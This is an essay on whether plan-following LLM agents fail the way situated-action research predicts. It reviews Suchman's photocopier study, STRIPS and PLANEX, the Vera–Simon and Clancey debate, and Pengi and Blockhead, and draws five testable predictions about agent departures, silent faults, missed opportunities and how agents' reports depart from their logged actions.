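# Do plan-following AI agents fail in the ways situated action research predicts?

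## Two views of what plans do, and what each predicts

Situated action is an account of how people get things done. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman set it out in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a thesis from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Researchers in artificial intelligence mostly assumed at the time that a purposeful actor forms a plan and then carries it out, roughly as a computer runs a program. Suchman argued instead that people make vague plans and draw on them, alongside everything else the situation offers, while they work out what to do. *What are plans for?* (1988), by Philip Agre and David Chapman, applied a similar argument to the design of robots and computer programs.

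For decades, researchers could do little to settle the matter with quantitative evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) notes that the planning programs of the period left no written account of their own work. But AI agents built on language models write a plan, act over many steps and then report what they did, while the surrounding software logs every action separately. Researchers can compare the plan, the report and the log to check how closely agents follow their plans, whether following them helps, and where things go wrong.

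### Agents that write plans

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. The action is often a tool call, a structured request to run a command, search a website or edit a file. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its instructions, tools, memory and control loop. Suppose someone asks such an agent to book a table for six near the office on Friday evening and send the guests an invitation.

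One common design is the loop from *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022), in which a language model reasons briefly, takes one action, and observes the result before reasoning again. On question-answering tasks where the model could look things up in Wikipedia, this worked better than producing actions without the reasoning. In the restaurant case, the agent might reason that it needs a list of places, search for one, read that the nearest restaurant is full until half past nine, and try the next. It never has to write down more than its next move. *As Expected?* (2026) contrasts this "reactive" design with one that issues actions in batches, and notes that a reactive agent has to process its context and reason again for every action, so the computation required increases as the history gets longer.

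The other common design has the model plan first and then execute. For the restaurant, the plan might be to find Italian places within a mile, pick the best reviewed, reserve for seven o'clock and send the invitation. How the plan is then used depends on the scaffold. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) separates two arrangements. The scaffold can give the plan as text to an ordinary ReAct loop, where the agent can read it but doesn't have to follow it. Or a fixed routing rule can pass the plan to an executor built for plans of that shape, so that the plan's structure determines the order of events. *ActionEngine* (2026), a system for operating websites and apps, goes further. The model writes the entire plan as a Python program in one call, and an executor runs the program a block at a time. If a block raises an error, the system falls back on a loop of observing, reasoning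 and acting until it has repaired the code or changed the plan.

### The plan as a program

The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who published *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* in 1960, would have found it quite natural to run a plan as Python code. Their opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, describes a gap between knowing and doing in the theories of their day. Edward Tolman had argued that a rat in a maze carries something like a map of it. His critic Guthrie replied that this leaves the rat "buried in thought", because a map with the food marked on it does not explain why the rat goes there. The book proposed that plans fill this gap. Its definition, which Suchman quotes at length, describes a Plan as a hierarchical process that controls the order in which an organism performs a sequence of operations, and as "essentially the same as a program for a computer".

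They knew that everyday plans look nothing like this. In their chapter, a person brushing their teeth decides to answer a pile of letters after lunch. "Rough, sketchy, flexible anticipations are usually sufficient," they write, and the details of stamps and envelopes can wait until they are needed. Agre later argued, in his part of Hammond, Agre and colleagues' *Execution-time Response* (1990), that the book mixes two different theories. If an agent fetches or builds a complete plan and executes it whole, the plan explains the structure of its behaviour, but the agent is almost entirely inflexible. An agent that puts its plan together piece by piece as it goes can adapt, but then there is no finished plan to explain that structure. Agre thought this ambiguity shaped much of the later research.

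According to Agre, STRIPS was the first system to build plans and execute them. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote it at the Stanford Research Institute to direct Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains how it works. STRIPS keeps a model of the world as a set of logical statements, such as "the robot is in room R1", "the box is in R2" and "door D1 connects R1 and R2". Each action has a precondition that must hold before the robot can take it, a delete list of statements to remove from the model, and an add list of statements to put in. STRIPS plans backwards from the goal. If the goal is to have a box in R1, it searches for an action whose add list includes "the box is in R1" and finds "push the box through the door". That action requires the robot to be in R2, so being in R2 becomes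 the next subgoal, and "go through the door" achieves it. The finished plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it.

A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plan, and did so more flexibly than its critics sometimes acknowledged. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes the method. For each step i of an n-step plan, PLANEX works out a set of facts K_i such that if K_i is true now, and the actions have the effects STRIPS expects, carrying out steps i to n will achieve the goal. Before every move, PLANEX checks whether it has already reached the goal. If not, it finds the highest i for which it can prove K_i and takes step i. It therefore skips steps that events have made unnecessary and repeats steps that did not work. If it can't prove any K_i, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

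Fikes traces an imagined run in which the robot must push three boxes together using a map with three errors. The map has the first box in the wrong place, omits another box and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unmapped box, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. When it arrives where the first box should be and touches nothing, it takes another picture and finds that this box is already next to the second one. PLANEX drops the step that would have pushed it there. Then the robot reaches the closed door, no K_i holds any longer, and STRIPS plans a route through two other doors.

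Agre and Chapman summed up the whole family of systems as ones in which "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb." The executive, or executor, carries out the plan. It applies no knowledge beyond what the plan contains, monitors only the conditions the planner listed, and hands control back when it runs into trouble.

### The plan as a resource

Suchman begins her thesis with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's comparison of two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator charts a course and spends the voyage staying on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before responding. A Trukese navigator sets off towards an island and responds to the wind, waves, stars and sound of water on the hull as he goes. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman claims that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, even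 when people have a chart. In her view, people use plans to think and talk about their actions beforehand and afterwards, but plans do not generate those actions. Vagueness is therefore not a defect in a plan, because a plan that leaves the details open can still be useful in circumstances its maker could not foresee.

Agre and Chapman state this view most sharply for designers. They call it plan-as-communication because they think using a plan resembles following directions from another person. The agent treats the plan as "one resource among others in continually redeciding what to do". In their example, three people who did not know the area walked about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, using one sentence of directions. The directions included crossing Essex Street, going "left up the hill" and taking the first right. Essex Street had no sign at that point, and "the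 hill" was clear only because a person standing at that corner can see just one. The directions left out a fence that forces a short detour, and the walkers had to avoid mistaking a driveway for the first right. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how much one sentence of directions leaves to the reader, and Agre and Chapman suspect that the list of such things is endless for any plan.

They raise four difficulties for plans as programs. The first is computational. Writing a plan that provably works amounts to automatic programming, and Chapman had proved that the problem gets rapidly harder as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. An LLM agent mostly escapes this difficulty because it writes a plausible plan without proving that it works. The other three carry over more easily. The second is that the world changes in ways the planner did not predict, for instance because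 other people act. The third is that a dumb executor needs the plan to spell out far more detail than anyone can supply in advance. A library of ready-made subplans helps only if each one works as specified in all circumstances, and such subplans are very hard to write. The fourth is that somebody or something has to connect the words of the plan to the objects in front of the agent. If a planner writes PUT-ON(A,B), for example, the agent still has to find out which block is A. This is easy if every block has a bar code, but identifying luggage at an airport or turnings on a road can take real work and a great deal of background knowledge.

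Of these, builders of agents have given the most attention to the unpredicted event, which Agre and Chapman divide into two kinds. Suppose you plan to go through the kitchen door to fetch a pen. A closed door is a contingency, because the plan no longer works as it stands. A pen lying on a desk just outside the kitchen is an opportunity, because the plan still works but it would be silly to carry on with it. Both call for a change of plan. You will probably notice the closed door because your next step fails, but you could miss the pen because it doesn't interfere with any step.

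By the late 1980s many AI researchers had accepted that robots could not execute plans blindly. They favoured interleaved planning, in which the executor returns control to the planner when something goes wrong, and the planner makes a new plan from there. Agre and Chapman compared this to "waiting for your car to hit something before bothering to change direction". They argued that the plan still describes an ideal future and the executor still has to force the world to match it, so the system thinks only when something goes wrong.

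That slightly understates what PLANEX could do. It skipped an unnecessary push without any breakdown in the plan's logic, but only because it was already checking whether box one was next to box two. If the robot had passed a trolley big enough to carry all three boxes, no K_i would have changed.

### Five predictions

Suchman wrote about people, including people using machines. Agre and Chapman wrote about machines, but much of their evidence came from people giving directions and playing video games, and they said they did not know whether the questions about plan use have the same answers for robots as for people. Applying any of this work to LLM agents is therefore an inference. None of the three made the predictions below in this form. Each prediction extends a particular passage to agents that did not exist when it was written.

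1. Competent agents depart from their plans routinely, and a departure is no sign of failure. The passage behind this concerns videotapes of pairs playing cooperative arcade games. When one player calls "Turn left!", the other usually does not turn left at once. She may have to reach the doorway first, or shoot a monster on the right that would otherwise get her in the back. One player in the tapes went past the turning to pick up an energy pod and then came back. Where no left turn existed and a right turn was obviously correct, a player might well turn right without comment. Agre and Chapman report that viewers would generally agree that the player had carried out the instruction. If LLM agents resemble these players, successful runs should be full of departures, and the amount of departure should reveal little about whether a run succeeded. The word "competent" is doing some work here.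 A weak agent may leave its plan because it has lost track of the task, so a link between departure and failure in a mixed group of agents would not refute the prediction by itself.

2. An agent that is bound to its plan fails most when a surprise triggers no check that the plan provides for. Agre and Chapman's executor interprets nothing that its sensors deliver except the conditions it has instructions to monitor, and they point out that some mistakes violate no precondition at all. You can perhaps put your trousers on over your shoes. Suchman makes a related complaint about PLANEX, which tracked the progress of the plan and assumed that the robot had moved accordingly, until its estimate of accumulated error grew large enough to trigger the camera. The restaurant agent would meet this problem if the booking site accepted its request but recorded the wrong Friday. That is a silent failure,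 a fault with no error message, and an agent that relied on error messages would go on to invite six people for the wrong evening. Silent faults are harder for everyone, though, so a fair test needs an agent without a plan facing the same fault.

3. Plan-bound agents miss opportunities more than they miss obstacles. This comes straight from the kitchen door and the pen: opportunities, Agre and Chapman write, are harder to test for "because they're less obtrusive". While reading the calendar, the restaurant agent might come across a colleague's existing reservation for eight at a suitable place that same evening. Nothing fails if the agent ignores it. PLANEX shows that the prediction needs narrowing, because a plan-bound agent can catch an opportunity that satisfies one of the plan's own conditions early. The opportunities it should miss are those that offer some other way to the goal.

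4. Much of the failure lies in relating the plan to the situation. Agre and Chapman hold that a large part of the work of using a plan goes into working out what it has to do with each situation the agent meets along the way, and that symbols like A and B hide this work. An agent may have a perfectly good plan and apply it to the wrong office, because the firm has two, or take a driveway for the first right. The prediction is the hardest of the five to test, since someone has to read the failed runs and decide whether the plan was bad or the agent misapplied a good one.

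5. Accounts given afterwards look more like the plan than the action did. Suchman writes that when people use plans to reconstruct what they did, they leave out the improvising and present the action as having followed the plan. Often they settle on a goal only when they come across something worth having, and then describe their earlier steps as leading there "all along". Agents that write reports offer a direct check, because the scaffold records the log and the agent does not compose it. Where plan and log disagree, the report should lean towards the plan.

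### The rival prediction

Defenders of planning explain the same troubles differently. They hold that plans do control action and that deviations are exceptions, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich restate their view. The psychologists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon made the best-known case for this side in 1993. On this view, an agent fails because its plan was poor, its model of the world lacked detail, or it monitored too little, and the remedy is a richer representation and better replanning. Departures from a good plan should then be uncommon and occur mostly in runs that went badly.

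Researchers have been building versions of this remedy since at least 1975. Sacerdoti's *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*, from that year, describes a system that plans a task at several levels of detail, gives a person more detailed instructions when they need them, and can resume planning from any point if an unexpected event upsets the plan. Several of Agre's fellow panellists in 1990 were working on similar repairs. James Firby replaced lists of primitive actions with sketchy plans made of tasks, and his system chose a method for each task only on reaching it. Kristian Hammond designed an agent to recognise opportunities. It stored a blocked goal in memory with a description of the conditions that would favour it, so that noticing those conditions later, while doing something else, would bring the goal back. If methods like Hammond's work widely, the third prediction applies to early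 planners but not much to plans in general.

Both sides accept that an executor misses what nobody told it to check. They disagree about whether adding checks can solve the problem. Suchman cites an exercise by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, everything that the speakers had understood by it. The more accuracy he demanded, the longer the task became, until the students gave it up as impossible. In Suchman's reading, they could not finish because each explanation created new things to explain, so no complete list existed. A planner who tries to write out every condition that might matter would be in the same position. The obvious reply is that a planner needs only a list good enough to make the remaining surprises rare or minor. Experiments can test whether that is achievable for a given kind of work.

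Replanning is a harder case because the two views become difficult to distinguish when an agent replans at every step. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson remarked in 1972 that many of their robot's execution problems would disappear if the system made a whole new plan after every step, but they dismissed the idea because it would take too much computation. *As Expected?* describes a modern version of this problem. A ReAct loop comes fairly close to replanning at every step, since the agent reconsiders its next move after each observation, though it need not rewrite the whole plan. But an agent that replans at every step is also continually redeciding what to do, which is Agre and Chapman's phrase for using a plan as a resource. Both views can therefore explain such an agent's success. Evidence on whether departures from the plan accompany failure, whether the agent misses opportunities, and how its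 final report is slanted distinguishes the views better.

### Does an LLM agent execute its plan at all?

All of this assumes that one can tell a plan-bound agent from one that uses its plan as a resource. PLANEX was clearly plan-bound, because it could only take a listed step, skip it, repeat it or ask for a new plan. An LLM agent is harder to classify because it reads its plan as natural language. To follow the line "reserve for seven", it has to work out that seven is the hour and that the party is six. Agre and Chapman guessed that a plan for a user smarter than a programming-language interpreter might be "natural language, or something very much like it". They also proposed that using one's own plan is much like using someone else's. This is almost literally true for an LLM agent, because its own plan returns as text in its prompt. The planner and the executor can even be the same model,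 with the same knowledge of the world.

Coding agents already show some of this looseness. *From Plan to Action* (2026) examines scaffolds whose instructions give the agent a standard plan for repairing software: locate the bug, reproduce it, patch it and run the tests. Depending on the model, agents skip phases, reorder them or do things the plan does not mention. They seem to use plans the way Agre and Chapman had in mind, so the predictions about plan-bound agents should apply to *ActionEngine*'s Python programs but not to the ordinary ReAct loop.

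An agent that is free to reinterpret its plan may not do so, however. It may keep to the next line out of something like habit, even when what it has just read gives it good reason to stop. If LLM agents miss silent faults and better options when no software holds them to their plans, the rigidity must come from the model and the text in its context. The cleanest way to separate this rigidity from any the software imposes is to give the same model the same task with no plan, with a plan as advice, and with a plan that the scaffold enforces.

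## The photocopier study and the dispute it started

Suchman's main evidence comes from people trying to use a photocopier. Xerox had launched a large machine with many features and advertised that users only had to press the green button. Customers complained that it was too complicated. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded edition of her book on the study, Suchman (2007) recalls filming scientists and engineers at Xerox's Palo Alto centre as they struggled with the machine. She concluded that they struggled because they were unfamiliar with this particular machine, not because they lacked technical skill. Meanwhile, her colleagues built a program, which they called an expert help system, to coach users through each job. Suchman then filmed a second set of people, some of them eminent computer scientists, using the copier with the program for the first time.

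She chose tasks that earlier users had found difficult and left people alone with them. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged because two people sharing a one-person job have to tell each other what they think is going on. She insisted on video because, after about twenty hours of watching office workers use the copier, she was as confused as they were.

Suchman's transcripts have four columns. The first records what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second records the few actions it could detect. The third records what the machine displayed or did, and the fourth gives the designer's reason for that response. Only the middle two columns record what passed between user and machine. By comparing them with the outer two, Suchman could find when the user's understanding of the job began to differ from the designer's.

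### How the program followed its users

The program began by asking about the originals and the copies the user wanted. It used the answers to select a stored plan, which it presented as a series of displays. Each display ended with an instruction to do something the machine could detect, such as closing a cover. To choose the next display, the program started at the last step of the plan and checked that step's requirements. If one was unmet, it went back to the earlier step that would satisfy it and showed the instructions for that step.

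This is close to how PLANEX searched for the latest step it could usefully take, and it gave the copier some of the same flexibility. One pair had to restart a job because their original was larger than standard paper. The original was still on the glass with the cover closed, so the program skipped three instructions and displayed the one to press start. The pair expected a start button because they remembered one from the first attempt, and they never noticed that the program had behaved differently.

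The same pair later wanted two-sided copies of a bound document, which the copier could only make in two stages. The user first copied each page once to make a loose master copy, and then put the master through the automatic feeder. The pair made their master, but the final copies came out with the pages in the wrong order. When they tried again, the program displayed the instruction to start copying the bound document, because it had no record of the master and they had not changed their earlier answer that the original was bound. They tried to trick it by opening and closing part of the machine, which might have worked if they had chosen the right cover. In the end they changed their answer to say that the document was not bound, and one of them remarked that it no longer was.

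### The false alarm

Another pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. They copied the first page, and the display showed an instruction to slide the cover open and remove the original, which was the correct next step in making the master. But one of them had looked at the output tray and said, "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one." Her partner asked what they should do, and both studied the display for a long time.

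The job was going as planned, but the users had mistaken an intermediate product for a failed result, although an overview at the start was meant to prevent this. Anyone standing beside them could have explained the mistake in a sentence. But the machine had registered only that it had made one copy, as the plan required, so the program offered the next step. That would have suited users who wanted the next instruction, but these users wanted to know how to repair a fault.

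The misunderstanding persisted after the users finished the master. They guessed that the machine would make the other four copies by itself, waited eleven seconds, and then decided that they probably had to repeat the procedure five times. They only had to lower the document feeder until it latched. The display included this instruction, but Suchman suggests that they could only have taken it for tidying up, like putting away the bowls after baking a cake.

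### The garden path

In a garden path, the user makes a real mistake that neither the user nor the machine detects. In one case, two people wanted four copies of a loose three-page document. The instructions said to put all the pages in the feeder, but the pair do not seem to have read them, probably because they knew older copiers that took one page at a time. They put in the first page. The sensor registered paper, the display moved on to the start button, and four copies of page one came out.

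The display showed that the copies had been made, which was true whether the job was one page or three. One of the users looked at it and asked, "So it made four of the first?" Someone who knew the machine would have recognised the misunderstanding from that question. She removed the first page, as the program required, and put in the second. Because there was paper in the feeder again, the program returned to the instruction to remove the original. She thought this described the swap she had just made, so she waited for the machine to copy page two, while the program could not continue until she took the page out.

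The program checked for originals in the feeder, and the check succeeded, but it tested only whether paper was there, while the instruction concerned all of the user's pages. This is the kind of silent failure described in the second prediction, and the users' habits helped to hide it. They treated each new display as confirmation that their last action had been right, as people do with a reply in conversation. More than one pair closed the wrong part of the machine, which sent the program back to an earlier instruction, and at least one pair thought this was progress.

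### A problem of access

Suchman attributes the trouble to the machine's limited access to what its users were doing, rather than to the plan itself. In one successful sequence, a user read the program's instructions aloud while her partner carried them out. When the partner struggled with a latch, the reader repeated the instruction, and later she offered to reread another. Suchman remarks that the reader was doing well what the machine was designed to do. The reader was using instructions from the same plan, but she could watch her partner and hear her questions, whereas the machine had access to the user's behaviour only "through a key-hole".

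Suchman also draws on a 1982 thesis by Julie Burke, who compared ways of teaching someone to assemble a toy water pump. Burke found that whether instructor and learner could respond to each other mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written. Face-to-face instructors began with very brief descriptions and watched to see whether they needed to add more. Instructors who could not interact with the learner tended to give too much detail, apparently to prevent misunderstandings they could not correct later.

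The copier's designers could have given it better checks. Suchman concedes that a test for whether the feeder held more than one page is easy to imagine, but says that such a test substitutes for hearing what the user says, and that some versions of the problem would be easier to test for than others. The practical question is then how many misunderstandings a designer can anticipate. Her tapes are not enough to answer this. She gives no failure rates and has no comparison machine with more sensors or a different kind of plan, and she calls the method "a sort of uncontrolled experimentation". The study is good evidence of how these failures happen but poor evidence of how common they are. Suchman later described it as a study of people following instructions, not of copying in ordinary office work.

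### Vera and Simon's defence

In 1993 *Cognitive Science* published a long attack on situated action with several replies. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) argued that the systems people called situated were symbolic like any others, and that planning is important in everyday action.

Vera and Simon define a symbol as a pattern that stands for something, such as an object or a movement, and that a system can compare with other patterns. A symbol need not be a word, and its user need not be aware of it. They argue that even when a driver on a familiar road turns the wheel without thinking, the brain must turn a complicated pattern of light into something equivalent to "the road curves left", which then triggers something equivalent to "turn left". They apply the same reasoning to Rodney Brooks's mobile robots, which explored offices without a central map. The robots converted sonar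 readings into numbers and the numbers into commands to turn or halt, so by this definition they used symbols.

Their clearest demonstration uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one peg to another. The player moves one disk at a time, can use a third peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. One program solves the puzzle with a list of goals. To move three disks, it must first move the top two out of the way, and to do that it must first move the top one. It never inspects the pegs, so it fails if someone else moves a disk. A second program inspects the pegs before each move instead of keeping a list. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the goal peg and tries to move it there. If other disks are in the way, it tries to move the largest of them to the remaining peg, and so on until it finds a legal move.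 If someone rearranges the disks halfway through, the program carries on from the new position.

Vera and Simon argue that the second program meets all the criteria for situated action, yet it consists entirely of symbolic rules. They add that people new to the puzzle often use the same strategy, and that they tend to plan moves of whole stacks as they become skilled. This counts against the view that expertise means leaving plans behind. But one would expect planning to help in this puzzle, because nothing moves unless the player moves it.

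Vera and Simon criticize an example of planning from Suchman's 1987 book, which she based on her thesis. She wrote that a canoeist may plan a course through rapids, but once in the current "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill. Vera and Simon think experienced canoeists would find this very strange. They describe a good plan as a broad path that follows the main currents and avoids the obvious rocks. The canoeist leaves it to dodge an obstacle and then steers back to it, and its greatest merit is that fewer emergencies arise. Vera and Simon regard most plans as strategies for choosing each action based on current information. They also acknowledge that, on the same page, Suchman allowed that a plan might determine the conditions in which the canoeist starts. Neither side had collected data on canoeists. The claim that a planned route reduces emergencies is testable, but Vera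 and Simon support it only with common experience and the sayings of stunt performers.

They had better evidence from working machines. Navlab, a robot vehicle, drove a half-mile suburban route with three intersections. In one version, a neural network trained on a human driver's steering kept it on the road. The network could not work out which turns led to a destination, so a navigation program with a map chose them. Phoenix, a simulation of fighting forest fires, gave its bulldozers reflexes for escaping flames and a separate planning component for tasks that took hours, such as arranging for two bulldozers to meet. These systems show that plans help when a goal lies beyond what the sensors can detect. But Phoenix's planning component, like the photocopier, had a limited view of events. If a bulldozer fled from the fire, the component did not register the change until the next routine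 status check.

Vera and Simon say that a purely reactive system will probably ignore a surprise it cannot recognise, or respond to it wrongly. But they also concede that a planning system will not survive long unless it is good at detecting when the world departs from its model. This is close to what Suchman found wrong with the copier.

### Clancey's reply

Suchman (1993) and Agre (1993) replied in the same issue, Agre under the title *The Symbolic Worldview*. William Clancey (1993), of the Institute for Research on Learning, wrote a much longer reply, also called *Situated Action*. He accuses Vera and Simon of confusing two kinds of representation. One kind is the maps, recipes and sentences that people make and interpret. The other is a code that a scientist finds inside an organism, such as the relation between DNA and amino acids, which the organism itself does not interpret. If both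 count as symbols, Clancey argues, then vending machines, cats and people are all symbol systems, and the term is of little use to anyone designing a robot.

Clancey also denies that situated action rejects planning. He says its researchers want to explain how people create and use plans, as Suchman did when she studied people interpreting copier instructions. Whether a person carries a written plan or remembers one, they must still work out what it means in the present circumstances. Clancey illustrates this with MYCIN, a medical expert system. Its designers could record that a pregnant patient has weakened defences against infection, but the person answering the program's questions still had to judge whether a patient who had missed a period should count as pregnant. This is the fourth of Agre and Chapman's difficulties, that somebody has to connect the words to the case.

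Clancey goes further and proposes that the brain does not store descriptions or programs at all. Drawing on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, he suggests that perception and movement shape each other anew each time a person acts. The photocopier study provides no evidence for or against this claim about neurons.

### What evidence could settle

*Situated cognition*, a later commentary on the dispute, argues that it was over old problems that philosophers and psychologists already knew well. That seems right about symbols. Both sides can agree on everything that happens in Brooks's robots between a sonar reading and a turn, and further tests of the robots would not show whether the numbers in between count as symbols. The disagreement over the word is also smaller than it looks, since Clancey allows in the abstract of his reply that "symbol" can usefully describe neural maps as well as words,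 provided that scientists distinguish between them.

The two sides also disagree about what an explanation must do. Vera and Simon rest their case on programs that successfully simulate human thinking. Clancey accepts that such programs can describe and generate patterns of behaviour, but denies that they are the mechanism that produces the behaviour in people. A program's success at a task will not settle this disagreement alone, though brain research might eventually help.

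The disagreement about plans is partly about words. If a plan can be any strategy that chooses actions using current information, a canoeist who reacts to every wave may still be following one, and nothing the canoeist does could show otherwise. Suchman's word "abandon" caused the opposite problem, since it suggests that the plan no longer has any effect. In the 2007 edition, Suchman left the original text almost unaltered but added notes on words that had "proven problematic" in ways she had not foreseen. She restates the basic problem as incompleteness, meaning that plans and instructions cannot fully specify the circumstances in which people use them, so they depend on people to adapt. A canoeist following a broad path through the rapids fits this description. Suchman still maintains that users would have to make sense of the copier however much its interface or instructions improved.

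That leaves some questions that experiments can answer, including how much a plan reduces trouble, how many errors a given set of checks will miss, and whether failures like the garden path come from having a plan or from having too little information. On the last question, Vera and Simon cite Jill Larkin, who built a model of tasks such as making coffee that worked mainly from visible objects and kept very little in memory. She also recorded 100 errors that people made while making coffee, 70 of which happened because the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full. Vera and Simon say that these are just the errors to expect from someone who works from what is in view. Poor access to information therefore causes trouble for people who rely on the situation as well as for machines that rely on a plan. A copier program with no plan but the same paper sensor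 would also have been unable to tell that two pages were missing.

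## Pengi and the Tileworld, early programs with and without plans

The people in Larkin's study relied largely on what they could see. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that does the same in a video game. The program behaves as though it had a plan, although it neither makes nor follows one. In the game, Pengo, the player steers a penguin around a board of ice cubes and tries to kill hostile bees. A kicked cube slides in a straight line and may hit a bee. The bees can kick cubes back, and they move partly at random. Everything happens on one screen, so equipment that hides things is much less of a problem than in a kitchen.

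### How Pengi chooses a move

Pengi has a visual system, a simple motor system and a central system. The central system is made of combinational logic, circuitry whose output depends only on its present input, so it stores nothing from one moment to the next. The visual system stores a little information as markers on important places on the screen. It can also check whether two things line up or whether anything lies between them. The central system combines these operations into visual routines, an idea from the vision researcher Shimon Ullman. For example, to find where a sliding cube will stop, Pengi starts from the marker on the cube, scans in the direction of travel and places a second marker on the first thing it meets.

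A conventional program would give every bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34, and maintain a model of where each one was. Pengi instead tracks entities such as the-bee-I-am-chasing, which may be one bee now and a different bee a minute later. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls this deictic representation, because the meaning depends on the agent's situation, as the meaning of "here" depends on where the speaker is. The same rules then apply to whichever bee Pengi is chasing, and Pengi does not have to work out which object a symbol in a plan refers to.

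Agre and Chapman illustrate this with a position in which no cube lines up with the bee. If kicked, one cube, which they call the projectile cube, would slide right until it hit another, the stop cube, and come to rest directly above the bee. A planner would work this out in advance and write a plan with four steps: go to the left side of the projectile cube, kick it, go to the top of it, and kick it again. The executor would then have to keep checking for many things that could spoil the plan. The bee might wander off, a second bee might attack, or a bee might kick one of the cubes away.

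Pengi makes the same moves based on what it sees at each moment. If a cube next to the penguin lines up with a bee and nothing is in between, Pengi kicks it. If such a cube is nearby, Pengi moves towards it. If no cube lines up but Pengi can see a projectile cube and a stop cube in the right arrangement, it goes to the projectile cube to kick it at the stop cube. Once the projectile cube stops above the bee, the first two rules apply, so Pengi moves to the cube and kicks it at the bee.

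The planner's executor makes the last kick because its program counter, which records the next step, has reached four. Pengi makes the same kick because the cube, the bee and the penguin are in line, and it doesn't use the fact that it put the cube there.

Someone watching an undisturbed game could not tell the two programs apart. They would behave differently if, after the first kick, a bee knocked another cube into a better position. The executor would continue its four-step plan because no step had failed, whereas Pengi could take the easier shot. According to the third prediction, plan-bound agents will miss this kind of opportunity. Agre reports that Pengi regularly drops one routine for a better opportunity and sometimes returns to the first one later.

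The evidence that Pengi plays well is thin. Agre and Chapman say that it plays "a pretty decent game" with a partly finished circuit, and that it regularly does silly things in situations they have not wired it for. Their memo gives no scores and no trials against a planner. Agre and Chapman also did a good deal of planning when they designed Pengi. Agre describes the two-kick trick as one of the routines they foresaw when they built the circuit, and says they designed its tactics from an understanding of what tends to happen next in the game. He denies that the circuit is itself a plan, because using the word so broadly would make it almost useless. That seems reasonable, but since its designers had to think ahead, Pengi shows only that an agent can do without a plan while it acts. Both men accept that a harder version of Pengo might require a plan, perhaps as advice about which bees to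 attack first.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that designers cannot foresee enough, except in simple domains. He defined a universal plan as a function that assigns an action to every possible situation, so that an agent only has to look up what to do. He regarded Pengi as an approximate universal plan, which sometimes gives the wrong action.

His argument compares the number of such functions with the number of circuits that could compute them. If an agent has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and the readings are independent, there are 2^n situations. If the number of primitive actions is a, and the agent may take any combination of them, there are 2^a possible responses to each situation and (2^a)^(2^n) universal plans. In a circuit with g gates, each gate has two inputs and can be one of 16 types. The gates and actuators together need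 2g + a input signals, and each signal can come from any of the g gates or n sensors, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits.

For every plan to have its own circuit, there must be at least as many circuits as plans. In base-2 logarithms, this means 4g + (2g + a) × log(g + n) must be at least a × 2^n. The left side grows only a little faster than g, so the number of gates, g, has to grow almost as fast as 2^n. With a single action to take or not take, the circuit needs at least about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40.

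In Ginsberg's example, an agent must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9!, or 362,880, ways. He also imagines a baby who keeps moving the first block while the agent fetches the second. A person would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom. The right choice might depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is, and nobody can put all this into a table beforehand. Ginsberg thought approximate universal plans suited fast, simple tasks such as video games. For anything harder, he wanted an agent that could do better by thinking longer. He did not object to preparing for all reasonably likely contingencies, as long as the agent could replan when something else happened.

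Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same reasoning would make vision impossible, because an image has so many pixels. The argument applies to arbitrary functions, but real tasks have regularities that a small circuit can exploit. Pengi also keeps some state in its visual markers, so unlike a universal plan, it can respond differently to the same sensor readings.

Chapman then wrote a program called Blockhead to solve the fruitcake problem. Blockhead copies any stack of lettered blocks, starting at the bottom. It puts a marker on the block it is copying and looks for another block with the same letter. If there are blocks on top of the matching block, it moves them to the table one at a time without recording what they are. It then adds the matching block to the new stack, moves the marker up by one and repeats. He shows it solving a problem with 45 blocks, which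 have about 10^56 possible arrangements. The central circuit has 152 gates.

Blockhead is a good answer to the counting argument because it can ignore almost everything about the arrangement of the blocks. It only needs to find the next letter and clear whatever is on top. But the demonstration depends on Blockhead's visual system, which can read letters as a basic operation. Chapman also simplified the system by giving it direct access to the simulated blocks. Ginsberg had complained that an earlier solution worked only because its author invented sensors for the purpose. Chapman replies that, apart from reading letters, Blockhead's visual operations are general and fit what researchers know about human vision.

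Blockhead does nothing to solve the problem of the baby, however, because no rule in its circuit would lead it to shut a door. Chapman conceded that Pengi was specific to its domain, did not improve with practice and could not recognize certain kinds of new situation, although he expected that learning might remedy all three. He also thought that joining a classical planner to a reactive system would combine the worst features of both, because planning took so much computation and reactive systems looked ahead so little. That seems too pessimistic given Navlab, the robot vehicle that Vera and Simon cited four years later, which combined map-based navigation with reactive steering.

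### Why commit to a plan at all?

If thinking took no time, an agent would lose little by reconsidering everything at every moment. Pengi's circuit is simple enough that it can come close to doing this. The philosopher Michael Bratman started from the fact that thinking takes time and the world may change before the agent has finished. His solution was to treat a plan as a commitment that reduces how much thinking is left to do.

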